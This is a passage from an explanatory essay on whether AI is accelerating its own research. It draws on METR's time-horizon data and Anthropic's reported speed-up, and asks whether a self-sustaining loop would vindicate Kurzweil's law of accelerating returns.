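Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress. If the elasticity is 1 and researchers and computation contribute equally, doubling that output raises research effort only 1.4-fold. A twofold speed-up for Anthropic as a whole would therefore imply that output per researcher had much more than doubled, that other causes contributed, or that computation matters less than in this example.

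### Three kinds of growth

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. A July note by METR (2026) finds that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for research that AI does entirely by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last definition and says the company is "not there yet".

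It helps to look at the pattern of growth instead. Here are three invented examples:

| Pattern | Growth in four successive years | Researchers and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | 3×, 3×, 3×, 3× | Any |
| Shorter doubling time | 3×, 3×, 6×, 6× | Any |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 3×, 4×, 6×, 10× | Constant |

METR's time horizons show at least the first pattern. Their shorter doubling times in recent years and the faster gains at Anthropic are good evidence of the second, although its size is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* argues that rising spending on reinforcement learning could also shorten the doubling time, even if AI did no research.

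None of the data show the third pattern. Observing it directly would require a company's progress to accelerate while its human staff and hardware stayed constant. Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing about fourfold a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration may still depend on steady growth.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can also speed up progress considerably. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the loop has about 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If outside research effort rises by an extra 1%, the resulting improvement in AI adds another 0.6%, which leads to a further 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If outside effort keeps growing steadily, progress eventually becomes about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. This is compatible with METR's estimate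 of a twofold speed-up. But if companies stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow.

The loop could still cross the threshold. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in AI should add more to research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that this has been happening lately. METR considers several ways an acceleration might stall, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The data from 2026 make such an acceleration more plausible than a year earlier, but they cannot show how long it would last.

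### Would it vindicate Kurzweil?

If the loop became self-sustaining, Kurzweil would deserve credit for the mechanism. His basic equation makes knowledge grow in proportion to computing power, which is close to assuming that computers do the research. But he was describing the twentieth century, when people did nearly all the research. Computers helped engineers design chips but could not replace them, and the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going.

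The law of accelerating returns is supposed to cover every evolutionary process, including past technologies. An acceleration that begins when AI can replace researchers would suggest a narrower rule instead of confirming that law: a technology can accelerate by itself once it can do the work of improving itself. Kurzweil's 2024 version of the law, which covers only information technologies, is closer to this rule, but it still describes an acceleration that has been going on for decades.

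Kurzweil could answer that AI will bring acceleration to everything else, and the research equation partly supports this. Bloom and colleagues' figures for corn imply one of the least favorable exponents in their data, φ = −5.4. Even so, if λ = 1 and AI doubled the effective research effort on corn every year, the equation implies that yields would grow by about 11% a year, far faster than in the past. But better software does not make corn grow faster, so breeders have to wait a growing season for the results of a field trial, and a plant can use only so much sunlight. Experiments could therefore hold back progress in a field like this even more than in AI research.
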